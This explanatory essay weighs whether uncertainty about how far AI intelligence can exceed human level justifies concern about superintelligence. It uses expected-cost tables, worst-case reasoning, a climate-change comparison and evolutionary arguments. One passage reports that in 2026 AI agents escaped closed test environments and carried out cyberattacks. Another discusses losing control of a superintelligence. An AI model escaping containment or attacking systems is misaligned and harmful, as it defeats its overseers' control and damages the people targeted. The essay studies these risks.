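# Whether uncertainty about the ceiling of intelligence justifies concern about superintelligence

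## What a ceiling on intelligence means

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work that matters. Nobody has built such a system, and nobody knows how far beyond human ability one could go. The limit may be far above the most intelligent people who have ever lived, or only slightly above them. According to one argument, this uncertainty is itself a reason for concern. If there is a fair chance that the limit is high, and a machine close to a high limit could cause a catastrophe, then the danger deserves attention even from people who think the limit is probably low. Critics dispute almost every step of this argument, and much of the disagreement is about what "ceiling" means.

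### Intelligence and the human level

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites a collection of more than seventy definitions of intelligence and uses one that applies to both machines and people: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Breadth matters as much as skill under this definition, so Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, had very little intelligence because it could only play chess, while a dog has a good deal more because it can cope with many kinds of situations.

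In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stipulates that intelligence means a system's behaviour and its dispositions to behave, which sets aside whether a machine is conscious or "really" understands anything. He reasons that a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. He also distinguishes intelligence from speed, so a machine that has the same thoughts as a person a thousand times faster is not, in his terms, more intelligent. Hutter finds this distinction harder to draw, because many programs come up with better answers when they have more computing time, so extra speed improves their decisions.

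Another worry is that intelligence is not one thing. Chalmers grants that this worry is reasonable and shows how to do without the word. We can instead compare systems on particular capacities, such as writing programs or doing science, and ask how closely gains in one go along with gains in another, which he regards as an open question. A machine could therefore reach a limit in one kind of work while it still had a long way to go in another.

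"Human level" can mean the level of an average person, the best person, or humanity as a whole. Chalmers distinguishes between AI that is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI that is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the most capable people in almost every area, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. He explicitly excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not single intellects and are worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a higher threshold, requiring capabilities that far surpass those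 of "biological humanity as a whole".

It makes a large difference whether a machine is compared with the best individuals or with humanity as a whole. No individual could design and build an airliner, but humanity builds them routinely, using its libraries, instruments, factories and division of labour. A machine could therefore beat the best individual in every field and still fall well short of what eight billion people with their tools achieve together. Tools also complicate the comparison with individuals, because a person solves problems better with a computer than without one. Chalmers deals with this by fixing the baseline at current human standards and counting a brain with implants as artificial. Most of the literature follows Bostrom and compares the machine with the best individuals.

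### Three limits that share one name

The theoretical ceiling is the highest level of intelligence that logic and physics allow. Winikoff (2017), a professor of information science, gives examples of known limits. Nothing can travel faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that no program can solve certain problems and that none can solve certain others efficiently. He takes these limits to suggest that intelligence quite possibly has one too, though they do not show where it would be.

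The reachable level is the highest level that AI development would attain, given the available computing power, data and ideas. It cannot be higher than the theoretical ceiling, and it may be much lower. Hutter illustrates the difference with two games. A person or a simple program can learn the optimal strategy for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), and so reach the ceiling. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to follow every possible line of play to the end of the game and choose the best, but no computer can carry out that search in practice. Human and machine chess players can only get closer to perfect play. Hutter remarks that the universe might contain enough matter to build an optimal chess player, though probably not an optimal player of the board game Go.

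Development could also stall for reasons unrelated to physics. Chalmers imagines a series in which each generation of machines designs the next, but the improvements shrink: 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Compounded, the gains level off at about 21 per cent above the starting point. An observer would see a ceiling, but it would be a limit of this method of improvement. Far more intelligent machines might still be possible, even though this method could not produce them.

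The remaining sense of "ceiling" is the limit on what intelligence can accomplish in a given task. No amount of intelligence would let a player of noughts and crosses force a win against a competent opponent. Relatedly, Chalmers asks whether a machine that became vastly better at designing other machines would also become better at science, warfare or making peace. If it did not, an enormous increase in one kind of intelligence might change little of what people care about.

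Writers who confuse these limits tend to misunderstand one another. The observation that the human brain is nowhere near the physical limits of computation concerns the theoretical ceiling, and the reachable level could still be modest. Even a perfect forecaster could not predict next year's weather, but this is a limit on one task and leaves open how intelligent a forecaster could be.

How close a program appears to the ceiling also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose that perfect chess scores 1 and that two programs score 0.9 and 0.99. The programs are then close to each other and to the ceiling. Hutter considers rescaling each score I to 1/(1 − I). The programs now score 10 and 100, and the score for perfect play becomes infinite, although neither program plays any differently. He finds the original scale more natural, since 0.999 is only a little better than 0.99, but adds that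 a tiny margin may decide everything among near-perfect competitors, much as a fraction of a second decides a race. A claim that the ceiling is "near" or "far" therefore needs an explanation of what that distance would mean in practice.

### Headroom

A ceiling on intelligence is often easier to consider one task at a time. Headroom is the gap, on a given task, between the best human performance and the best possible performance. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, describes two ways headroom can be small. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nobody, however intelligent, can do it well.

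A superintelligence would have no advantage over a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses or at calling a fair coin toss. Noughts and crosses is easy enough that an attentive adult never loses, and no machine can improve on that. Calling a coin toss is hard, but people are right half the time and so is the best possible predictor, because no information available before the toss helps predict how the coin will land.

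Chess lies between these extremes, and so presumably does most important work. Doctors make some diagnostic errors because they overlook evidence, and a better mind could avoid these. They make others because the evidence did not yet exist when they had to decide, so greater intelligence would not help. Headroom is the share of errors that a better mind could avoid, and for most tasks nobody has measured it.

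### Credence and expected cost

The argument from ignorance also uses two terms from decision theory. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that his credence in human-level AI before 2100 was over one half. Expected cost is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. If a homeowner has a credence of 1 in 100 that a flood will do £50,000 of damage this year, and expects no damage otherwise, the expected cost is £500.

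The expected cost can be large even when the outcome is unlikely, if the outcome is costly enough. A householder can check an estimated 1 in 100 chance of flooding against decades of flood records. No such record exists for the ceiling of intelligence, and one of the main disputes is whether a probability estimated without one can be relied on at all.

### How the question arose

Speculation about machines that surpass their makers goes back to the first years of the computer. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) traces the modern discussion to the mathematician John von Neumann, who predicted an "essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not go on as before. Later writers took up the reasoning of the British statistician I. J. Good. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later writers date to 1965, opens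 by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

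Good's reasoning works only if there are better machines left to design, and the ceiling determines how many steps that remains true for. Chalmers made this assumption explicit more than forty years later. His list of obstacles to an intelligence explosion includes "limits in intelligence space", the possibility that humans are already at or near the top, though he thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped there. Two years later, Hutter asked whether people might already be near-optimal at achieving their goals. He doubted it but said he could not rule it out.

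Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a much wider public in 2014. Brundage (2015) reviewed it and judged it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. Wider attention led to a dispute over whether the subject deserved serious discussion. Eden describes critics who dismissed it as the "Rapture of the Nerds", and an American think tank that called the physicist Stephen Hawking and others who voiced concern fear-mongering luddites. He also reports that no participant in a 2009 conference track on the topic argued for ignoring the risks of AI. That is weak evidence of agreement, because people who think a topic is worthless seldom attend a conference about it.

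One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 set of guidelines for AI research, advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI (Conn, 2017, *How Smart Can AI Get?*). In October of that year, Winikoff also wrote that nobody knows whether intelligence has an upper limit, but he concluded that superintelligence is therefore speculation and that alarm about it draws attention away from real and pressing problems.

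The dispute has since moved into politics. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures, including AI researchers, Nobel laureates and national security officials, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Public concern rose sharply in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped closed test environments and carried out cyberattacks. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would halt superintelligence development until a new Cabinet-level department could oversee it.

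Machines have long outplayed the best humans at chess and Go, and by October 2026 the leading AI systems also matched or beat specialists on many hard tests of mathematics and programming. Their abilities remain uneven, and nobody has demonstrated a system that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive work. The incidents of 2026 are relevant to how much harm AI can do at its present level, but they are poor evidence about how much more capable it can become.

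Writers have taken four positions in response to that uncertainty. Some hold that the ceiling is far above the human level and that AI development could get a good part of the way towards it. Their direct opponents hold the near-ceiling view, that intelligence cannot go far beyond the human level. Other critics leave the height of the ceiling open because they think the returns to intelligence, meaning the additional success or power that a given increase in intelligence brings, are too small for even a very intelligent machine to gain much. The remaining critics argue that, wherever the ceiling is, not knowing its height is no reason for concern.

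## The argument from expected cost

People who make the argument from ignorance can grant their opponents more than a probably low ceiling. They can also accept that AI development may stall well short of it, and that a highly intelligent machine might do no harm. They only deny that anyone can be sure enough of these things to ignore the alternative. In steps, the argument is:

1. Nobody knows how high the ceiling of intelligence is.
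2. The probability that it is far above the human level is not negligible.
3. If it is that high, AI development might reach a level far above the human one.
4. A machine at that level could cause a catastrophe.
5. Precautions are cheap compared with the expected cost of that catastrophe.
6. So people have reason to be concerned, and to take precautions, now.

Whether AI could become far more intelligent than people, and whether such an AI could cause a catastrophe, are empirical questions that nobody can settle today, though future events might. The cost of precautions is also partly an empirical question, but weighing it against lost lives requires a value judgement. The opening claim, that nobody knows the ceiling, is about the state of the evidence, and the disagreement among writers supports it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* contrasts Bostrom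 and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that an AI could leap rapidly to a dominant position over humanity, with Anderson and Lawrence, who think the complexity of the world limits how well anything can predict it and therefore how intelligent anything can be.

The step from "nobody knows" to "the probability is not negligible" requires a rule for handling ignorance as well as evidence. The rule is to spread credence over the possible answers. A person could reject it by agreeing that the height of the ceiling is unknown and declining to put any probability on it. The conclusion also depends on a second rule, missing from the list, that people should weigh outcomes by their expected cost rather than plan only for the most likely outcome or wait for proof. Critics who deny that uncertainty justifies concern mostly object to one of these two rules.

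*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) reasons by both rules. It defends the case that AI threatens human existence, but concedes that an objection from moral philosophy would defeat that case if it were correct. The author doubts the objection but cannot rule it out, so he treats it as a matter of probability. He writes that the risk is therefore still above zero, and that people should go on treating the conclusion as correct. A risk above zero is not enough to justify this, because almost any disaster that someone can describe has a probability above zero. The author presumably has a much higher probability in mind, since he thinks the objection is probably wrong. His argument needs a probability high enough that, multiplied by the harm, it outweighs the cost of the precaution.

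The word "now" in the conclusion needs separate support, since people could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections to worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) classify a group of these objections as "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry" and regard this reasoning as a mistake. They argue against waiting because safety methods may take longer to develop than dangerous machines, and they compare delay to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is on fire. The computer scientist Michael Littman, one of the sceptics they quote, replied to this sort of point in 2015 that designing safeguards for a machine nobody understands is like engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI systems are already in use and that researchers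 have published a good deal of safety work on them. Littman's objection is weaker today than it was in 2015 because researchers can now test safeguards on capable systems, although a safeguard that works on these might fail on a far more intelligent one.

### A worked example

Applied to the possible heights of the ceiling, the expected-cost sum is:

expected harm = Σ P(c) × H(c)

Here c is a possible height of the ceiling, P(c) is the credence that the ceiling is at that height, and H(c) is the expected harm if it is. Σ is the sum over all the heights. H(c) has to account for the chance that AI never gets near the ceiling. For example, if the ceiling is far above us, AI development might have a 25 per cent chance of reaching a dangerous level and, if it does, a 40 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe, given a far ceiling, would then be 10 per cent.

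The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them.

| Where the ceiling is | Credence | Chance of catastrophe if it is there | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the human level | 0.7 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Moderately above it | 0.2 | 2% | 0.40% |
| Far above it | 0.1 | 10% | 1.00% |
| All cases | 1.0 | | 1.47% |

The overall chance of catastrophe is 1.47 per cent, and the least likely case accounts for 68 per cent of that. A planner who prepared only for the most likely case, a ceiling near the human level, would estimate the risk at 0.1 per cent, which is too low by a factor of nearly fifteen. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the expected loss would be about 118 million lives, compared with the planner's estimate of 8 million. A person can therefore believe that the ceiling is probably low and still think that most of the danger comes from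 the chance that it is high.

The same table shows what critics would have to change. A critic who is certain that the ceiling is not far above us can move that 0.1 of credence to the near case. The total is then 0.48 per cent, still almost five times the planner's figure, because a moderately high ceiling remains possible. A critic who thinks that extra intelligence would bring little extra power can keep the credences and set the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent for every ceiling. The total is then 0.1 per cent whatever the credences are, so uncertainty about the ceiling adds nothing to the danger.

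A weakness of the argument is that the total depends mostly on the far-ceiling case, which has the least evidence. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1 per cent instead of 10, the total falls from 1.47 to 0.57 per cent, and at 20 per cent it rises to 2.47. No present evidence could settle which of these numbers is right. Still, the sum shows that a low best guess about the ceiling is not enough to make the risk small unless one is also confident about the cases where that guess is wrong.

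### When more uncertainty means more danger

Knowing less about the ceiling of intelligence should make some people worry more, but not others, depending on their best guess of where it is.

The level AI can reach could be placed on a scale where 0 is the level of the best humans and 2 is a danger threshold, at which a machine becomes able to cause a catastrophe. This example assumes that a person's beliefs about where development will end up follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on their best guess. The standard deviation measures how unsure they are, with about two thirds of the probability lying within one standard deviation of the best guess. The chance that AI passes the threshold is then as follows.

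| Best guess | Fairly sure (standard deviation 0.5) | Very unsure (standard deviation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, below the threshold | 2% | 31% |
| 3, above the threshold | 98% | 69% |

If someone's best guess is 1, safety depends on that guess being about right. Widening the curve puts more of it past the threshold, so their estimate of the chance of danger rises from 2 to 31 per cent. Someone whose best guess is 3 already expects danger, and a wider curve mostly adds ways for them to be wrong, so their estimate falls from 98 to 69 per cent. Anyone whose best guess is exactly 2, the threshold, puts the chance of danger at 50 per cent however unsure they are.

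So the argument from ignorance is strongest against people who think AI will probably not get very far. Those who already expect it to go far above the human level do not need the argument, and on this simple model admitting more doubt should make them slightly less worried, although 69 per cent is still high. Someone with a low best guess can reply that they are fairly sure of it. If they have good evidence that AI progress will stop soon, their curve is narrow and 2 per cent is the right answer for them. The dispute is then about whether anyone has such good evidence.

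The model does not determine how wide the bell curve should be, and very wide curves give strange results. With a best guess of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, the chance of passing the threshold is 46 per cent. That figure comes entirely from assuming a very wide curve, so it is not evidence about AI.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues more generally that scepticism about a scientific model should lead to more caution where ruin is possible, because uncertainty raises the probability of ruin. This is correct when ruin lies in the tail of the distribution, among the unlikely extremes, as it does for the person whose best guess is 1. How much the uncertainty matters depends on how quickly probabilities fall in the tail. In a thin tail, such as that of the bell curve, they fall very fast. The paper gives the example of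 a chance of ruin that rises from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, which is ten billion times larger but still nothing to worry about. In a fat tail, probabilities fall slowly, so the chance of ruin is substantial from the start and extra uncertainty adds noticeably to it.

### The shape of the damage curve

A threshold model is crude because it assumes that harm jumps from nothing to catastrophe at a single point. Harm might instead rise gradually as AI becomes more capable. Whether uncertainty then adds to the expected harm depends on how the curve of harm against capability bends.

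Suppose the damage is the square of the capability level. If AI is certain to reach level 2, the damage is 4. If it is equally likely to reach level 1 or level 3, the average level is still 2, but the average damage is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. The average rises because reaching level 3 instead of level 2 adds 5 to the damage, while reaching level 1 subtracts only 3. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. When the damage curve is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as it rises, the average damage over a range of outcomes exceeds the damage at the average outcome. If the damage were twice the level, it would average 4 in both cases, and uncertainty would make no difference. If the curve flattened as it rose, as a square root does, uncertainty would lower the expected damage slightly, from 1.41 to 1.37.

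In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) ran this calculation for global warming. They drew 10,000 possible values for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, kept the average at about 3 °C, and again assumed, for illustration, that damage rises with the square of the warming. When the standard deviation of the warming was about 0.5 °C, the average damage was 9.27 in arbitrary units. When it was about 2.5 °C, the average damage was 14.83, about 60 per cent higher, although the average warming had not changed.

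Applying the same result to AI requires a reason to think that the damage curve is convex. *AI Safety* (2024), a paper on whether safety work might backfire, compares AI development to a climber who is bound to fall eventually and will fall harder from higher up. The paper allows that a more powerful AI might help people build better safety devices, but says the expected damage could still be greater from a high fall than from a low one. If so, the curve rises, but it need not be convex. It could rise in a straight line or level off, and in either case Jensen's inequality would give uncertainty no extra weight.

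The curve should also flatten eventually, because a catastrophe cannot kill more people than there are. Once a machine is intelligent enough to destroy humanity, extra intelligence might make the worst outcome more likely but cannot make it worse. The curve would then be S-shaped, convex at the bottom and flattening towards the top, and the danger threshold above is an extreme version. This explains why the two results agree. Uncertainty raises the expected harm for people whose best guess is on the lower, steepening part of the curve, and lowers it for people whose best guess is near the top.

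How much the ceiling matters depends on the level of capability at which harm rises steeply. If AI at roughly the human level could do most of the damage that AI can ever do, for instance because very many copies could work together, the ceiling hardly matters and people should be concerned even if it is low. If harm only becomes serious far above the human level, the case for concern depends on whether AI can get there. The argument from ignorance about the ceiling is most useful for cases between these two, in which today's capabilities are tolerable and much higher ones would not be.

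### The Capability Caution Principle

The Capability Caution Principle, one of the Asilomar guidelines, advises against strong assumptions about the limits of AI because there is no consensus. Read literally, it rules out assuming that AI has no limit as well as assuming that it will stop at the human level. Conn, who interviewed researchers about the principle for the Future of Life Institute, explained it in stronger terms, saying that until there is concrete evidence of what AI can achieve, it is safer to assume that no upper limit exists. Acting as if the most alarming answer were true needs more defence than leaving the question open.

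Two of the researchers defended it. Stefano Ermon of Stanford University said that people a century ago would have struggled to imagine the present, and concluded that when prediction is this difficult it is better to play it safe. His example supports the claim that prediction is difficult, but that difficulty means AI might do much less than people expect as easily as much more. His conclusion also depends on the assumption that underestimating AI would do more harm than overestimating it.

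Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the survey of sceptics, said that in his own field, researchers in cryptography and complexity theory assume the worst case by default. He argued that safety researchers should likewise assume that AI will become maximally capable and prepare for that, because "if we are wrong we will still be in great shape."

The others who agreed with the principle had different reasons. Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president at IBM Research, did not want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become, and his colleague Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit to what people and AI systems could achieve together. Dan Weld of the University of Washington objected to unjustified assumptions of any kind, though he worried that the principle would distract from more urgent problems. Broad support for the Capability Caution Principle is therefore poor evidence of support for precaution,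 since Banavar and Rossi agreed with it because they were hopeful about AI.

### Worst-case reasoning and expected cost

Yampolskiy's argument is often confused with the argument from expected cost. Both support taking a high ceiling seriously, but expected-cost reasoning involves weighting each possible ceiling by its probability, while Yampolskiy's worst-case reasoning involves planning for the most dangerous one.

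In the worked example, a worst-case planner assumes the ceiling is far and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, while an expected-cost planner puts it at 1.47 per cent. If new evidence cuts the credence in a far ceiling from 0.1 to 0.01 and shifts the other 0.09 to the near case, the expected-cost figure falls to 0.58 per cent. The worst-case figure would stay at 10 per cent until someone ruled out the far ceiling completely.

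The difference affects how much each planner would pay for a precaution. One that halves the chance of catastrophe at every ceiling reduces the risk by about 0.7 percentage points in the expected-cost planner's estimate and by 5 points in the worst-case planner's, nearly seven times as much. Both will take the precaution if it costs almost nothing, but they may well choose differently if it is expensive.

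Yampolskiy's closing remark assumes that preparing for maximally capable AI would require little sacrifice. Otherwise, a society that prepared for such AI and never got it would not be in great shape. Adding a few more safety researchers would require little sacrifice, but a long halt to AI development might not, because people would lose whatever benefits the machines could have brought in the meantime. How much precaution the argument can support depends a good deal on the size of that loss.

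His comparison with cryptography is also looser than it looks. Cryptographers assume the worst because an attacker may look for the weakest point and use it. But most modern ciphers are secure only against attackers with limited computing power, and designers choose key lengths with that limit in mind. They plan for the worst case within a bound they have reason to believe in. Nobody knows such a bound for AI, and a planner who assumes a "maximally capable" machine without any bound may find that no precaution would be enough.

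Lewandowsky and colleagues describe the same choice in climate policy. Cost-benefit analysis weighs each outcome by its probability, while the precautionary principle concentrates on the outcome in which the threat is real and nobody has acted. They report a standard criticism of the precautionary principle, that it gives no guidance when the precaution is itself dangerous, as when cutting emissions means building more nuclear power stations. Expected-cost reasoning can in principle deal with such cases by including the dangers of the precaution in the sum, but it needs probabilities. Worst-case reasoning does not, which is an advantage for Yampolskiy's approach on a question where any probability is open to challenge.

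### The comparison with climate change

Climate economists have developed the argument from uncertainty much further than writers on AI have. It began partly as a reply to politicians and commentators who cited scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cutting emissions. In the simulation by Lewandowsky and colleagues, widening the spread from 0.5 to 2.5 °C around the same average raised the chance of more than 5 °C of warming from 0.06 to 14.5 per cent. It also raised the chance of less than 2 °C, which many people regard as fairly safe, from about 1 to 42.5 per cent. Expected damage still rises, because the damage curve is convex and the hottest outcomes do by far the most harm.

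In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), the economist Martin Weitzman describes a race in the tail of the distribution between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damages rise. He compared a thin-tailed bell curve with a fat-tailed distribution, both fitted so that warming from doubled carbon dioxide had an even chance of exceeding 3 °C and a 15 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. The two are hard to tell apart in the middle, where most of the evidence is. But the fat-tailed curve gives a 1.4 per cent probability of warming of 10 °C or more, about 20,000 times the thin-tailed curve's probability of less than one in a million.

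A fair chance of a very high ceiling on intelligence is alarming only if harm also rises steeply with capability. The argument about climate change has the same structure. Weitzman points out that, under a damage curve then common in economic models, 10 °C of warming would cost only 19 per cent of world output, which is equivalent to lowering annual growth from 2 to 1.9 per cent for two centuries. If damage were that mild, even a fat tail of extreme warming would hardly affect policy. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, Weitzman examines the assumptions about the tail and the damage curve together, and treats limits on greenhouse gases as a form of insurance.

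Weitzman also considers a policymaker who cannot decide between a fat-tailed expert and a thin-tailed one and gives each a 50 per cent chance of being right. He thinks the policymaker should not split the difference, because the consequences are so lopsided. Someone undecided between Bostrom and Lawrence could reason the same way. Weitzman includes "runaway rogue computers" in a list of other possible global catastrophes, although he finds climate change especially worrying and suggests that each of the others would need its own rough estimate.

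That estimate would be much harder to make for AI. Climate scientists have temperature records, physical models and air bubbles in Antarctic ice that record carbon dioxide levels over 800,000 years, and several lines of evidence converge on a warming of about 3 °C for doubled carbon dioxide. Lewandowsky and colleagues could therefore hold an accepted average fixed and vary the spread. There is no accepted average for the ceiling of intelligence, and with the danger threshold described above, a different best guess can reverse the effect of uncertainty. Even with the climate data, Weitzman called his attempt to put probabilities on extreme warming "little more than conjectural speculation".

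Another gap is that nobody has established a damage curve for AI. The economic models of climate change that Lewandowsky and colleagues reviewed all had convex damage curves, but a writer who applies Jensen's inequality to superintelligence has to assume convexity.

The timing of harm also differs between climate change and AI. Economists discount future costs, counting a loss as smaller the later it comes. At 5 per cent a year, a loss of $1 million in 300 years counts for less than 50 cents today. Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that discounting does not justify delay, because a more sensitive climate also warms faster and does the greater damage sooner. A higher ceiling on intelligence does not by itself speed up AI progress, and machines may take longer to approach it. The worst harms could therefore come later than milder ones, and discounting would reduce their weight. Over a few decades,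 though, the reduction is modest.

One part of the climate case may carry over better. Weitzman argues that waiting for more information makes sense when mistakes are reversible, and that mistakes about carbon dioxide are not. He takes from one study the rough rule that if all emissions stopped, about 70 per cent of the rise in concentration above pre-industrial levels would remain after a century and about 40 per cent after a thousand years. Losing control of a superintelligence might be just as hard to undo. But people can halt the training of an AI system, or switch off a system they still control, much faster than the atmosphere loses carbon dioxide. So waiting is less risky than in the climate case, as long as warning signs appear before control is lost.

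Finally, few people defend warming itself, but many defend intelligence. A high ceiling would raise the possible benefits of AI as well as the possible harms, and Banavar and Rossi had those benefits in mind when they supported the Capability Caution Principle. A sum of expected costs leaves out the benefits. A large total can therefore be a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't show that people would be better off if the ceiling were low.

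## The view that the ceiling is far above human level

The argument from expected harm requires only modest confidence that the ceiling is high. Many people who worry about superintelligence go further and think a high ceiling is likely. Their reasons come from how human intelligence evolved, how brains compare with computers, and what the mathematics of intelligence allows. Most of these reasons concern the theoretical ceiling. Some of the most careful critics don't dispute that ceiling but doubt that AI development would get anywhere near it.

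### Limits on the brain

*Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, an essay in *Skeptic* magazine, argues that machines could have minds many orders of magnitude larger and faster than ours because they face different constraints. A human baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the brain has to run on the calories a person can find. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while the largest data centres use hundreds of millions.

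Signal speed also constrains brains. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at a little over 100 metres per second, and light in an optical fibre travels more than a million times faster. A brain the size of a house would think slowly because signals would take so long to travel between its parts. A computer a hundred metres long can pass a signal from end to end in about half a millionth of a second, much less time than a nerve signal takes to cross a human head.

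So the limit on brains does not apply to every possible mind. It is unclear, though, how much intelligence the extra size and speed would add. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, which suggests that organisation matters a good deal. Evolution also gets close to physical limits in some cases. The light-sensitive cells in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light, and perhaps evolution has tuned the brain just as finely. But people can see much fainter stars through a telescope, because it collects light over a wider area. Even if the brain is about as good as 1.4 kilograms of tissue can be, a larger machine might outperform it in the same way.

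### The first species to build a civilisation

Bostrom and others also argue that humans should be close to the minimum level of intelligence needed to build a civilisation. Human ancestors became more intelligent over millions of years, and would have built a civilisation earlier if they had reached that level earlier. Once their descendants did build one, technology developed within a few thousand years, too fast for evolution to make anyone much cleverer. The first species to reach the minimum need not be near the ceiling, just as the Wright brothers' first powered flight, which covered 37 metres in 1903, was not near the limit of aviation.

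The step from "first" to "close to the minimum" is questionable. Our species is about 300,000 years old and farming only about 12,000. If an unstable climate or a sparse population kept people from building a civilisation sooner, they may be well above the minimum. Even if humans are close to it, the ceiling could still be just above them. The argument does defeat one reason for thinking that humans are near the top, which is that no other species on Earth comes close. The first species to build a civilisation would have no close rival wherever the ceiling was.

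### Small differences in brains, large differences in achievement

Evolution took about fifty million years and several major redesigns of the brain to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees. Getting from chimpanzees to humans took about five million years and only minor changes in structure, according to *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for general readers. The difference between an average person and Einstein required no further evolution, only ordinary variation.

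The *FAQ* compares two invented scales of intelligence. On the intuitive scale, a chimpanzee scores 30, a very dull person 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On a scale that reflects evolutionary effort, they score 60, 90, 98 and 100. An AI that gained two points a year would take 70 years to get from the dull person to Einstein on the first scale and five years on the second. If the second scale is more accurate, humans occupy a narrow band that a machine could pass through quickly. But that scale doesn't show how far intelligence extends beyond 100.

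This evidence supports a high ceiling only on the assumption that further small changes would keep making large differences. The comparison with apes gives some support to that assumption, but it has two weaknesses. First, a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the difference is small only in structure. Second, much of what separates people from chimpanzees is accumulated knowledge. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no writing, metal or wheels. Defenders of a high ceiling can reply that chimpanzees accumulate very little knowledge, and that people can accumulate it because of their intelligence.

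Differences among humans are weaker evidence. Chalmers observes that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. It also isn't obvious that the difference in design ability was small. Thorstad further objects that Chalmers takes his example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

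### Faster, larger and copied

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing system, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Hardware gives the most direct support to the idea of a speed superintelligence. Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations per second, and the fastest supercomputers now exceed 10¹⁸. The *FAQ* gives the example of moving a program as capable as Einstein to a computer 200 times faster. If Einstein had one revolutionary idea every five years, the program would have one about every nine days. This calculation leaves out the time that experiments take. Hutter notes that a mind that speeds up while its surroundings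 do not has more time to reflect on each observation, but he suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a limited amount of information.

The ease of copying AI systems supports the idea of a collective superintelligence. A surgeon or physicist takes about 25 years to raise and train and can't be copied, whereas anyone with the files and enough hardware can copy a trained AI system in minutes. Hutter doubts that numbers alone would produce an intelligence explosion. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he sees no reason to assume that adding individuals raises intelligence without limit, and he finds no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

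Neither speed nor copying shows that a quality superintelligence is possible. Hutter notes that many learning programs eventually stop improving, however much computing power they receive. But this may not matter for the argument from expected harm, because very many fast copies of a machine at roughly the human level might already do most of the damage. Even if the quality of human thought is close to the ceiling, machines might still greatly outperform people.

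### A measure of intelligence with a maximum

Hutter's own contribution is mathematical. With Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, he turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a number:

Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) × V(agent, e)

An agent here is anything that acts, observes the result and receives a reward. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment e, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(e) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment, so it is larger for more complicated environments. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards over all environments a computer could simulate, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. This weighting follows Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence.

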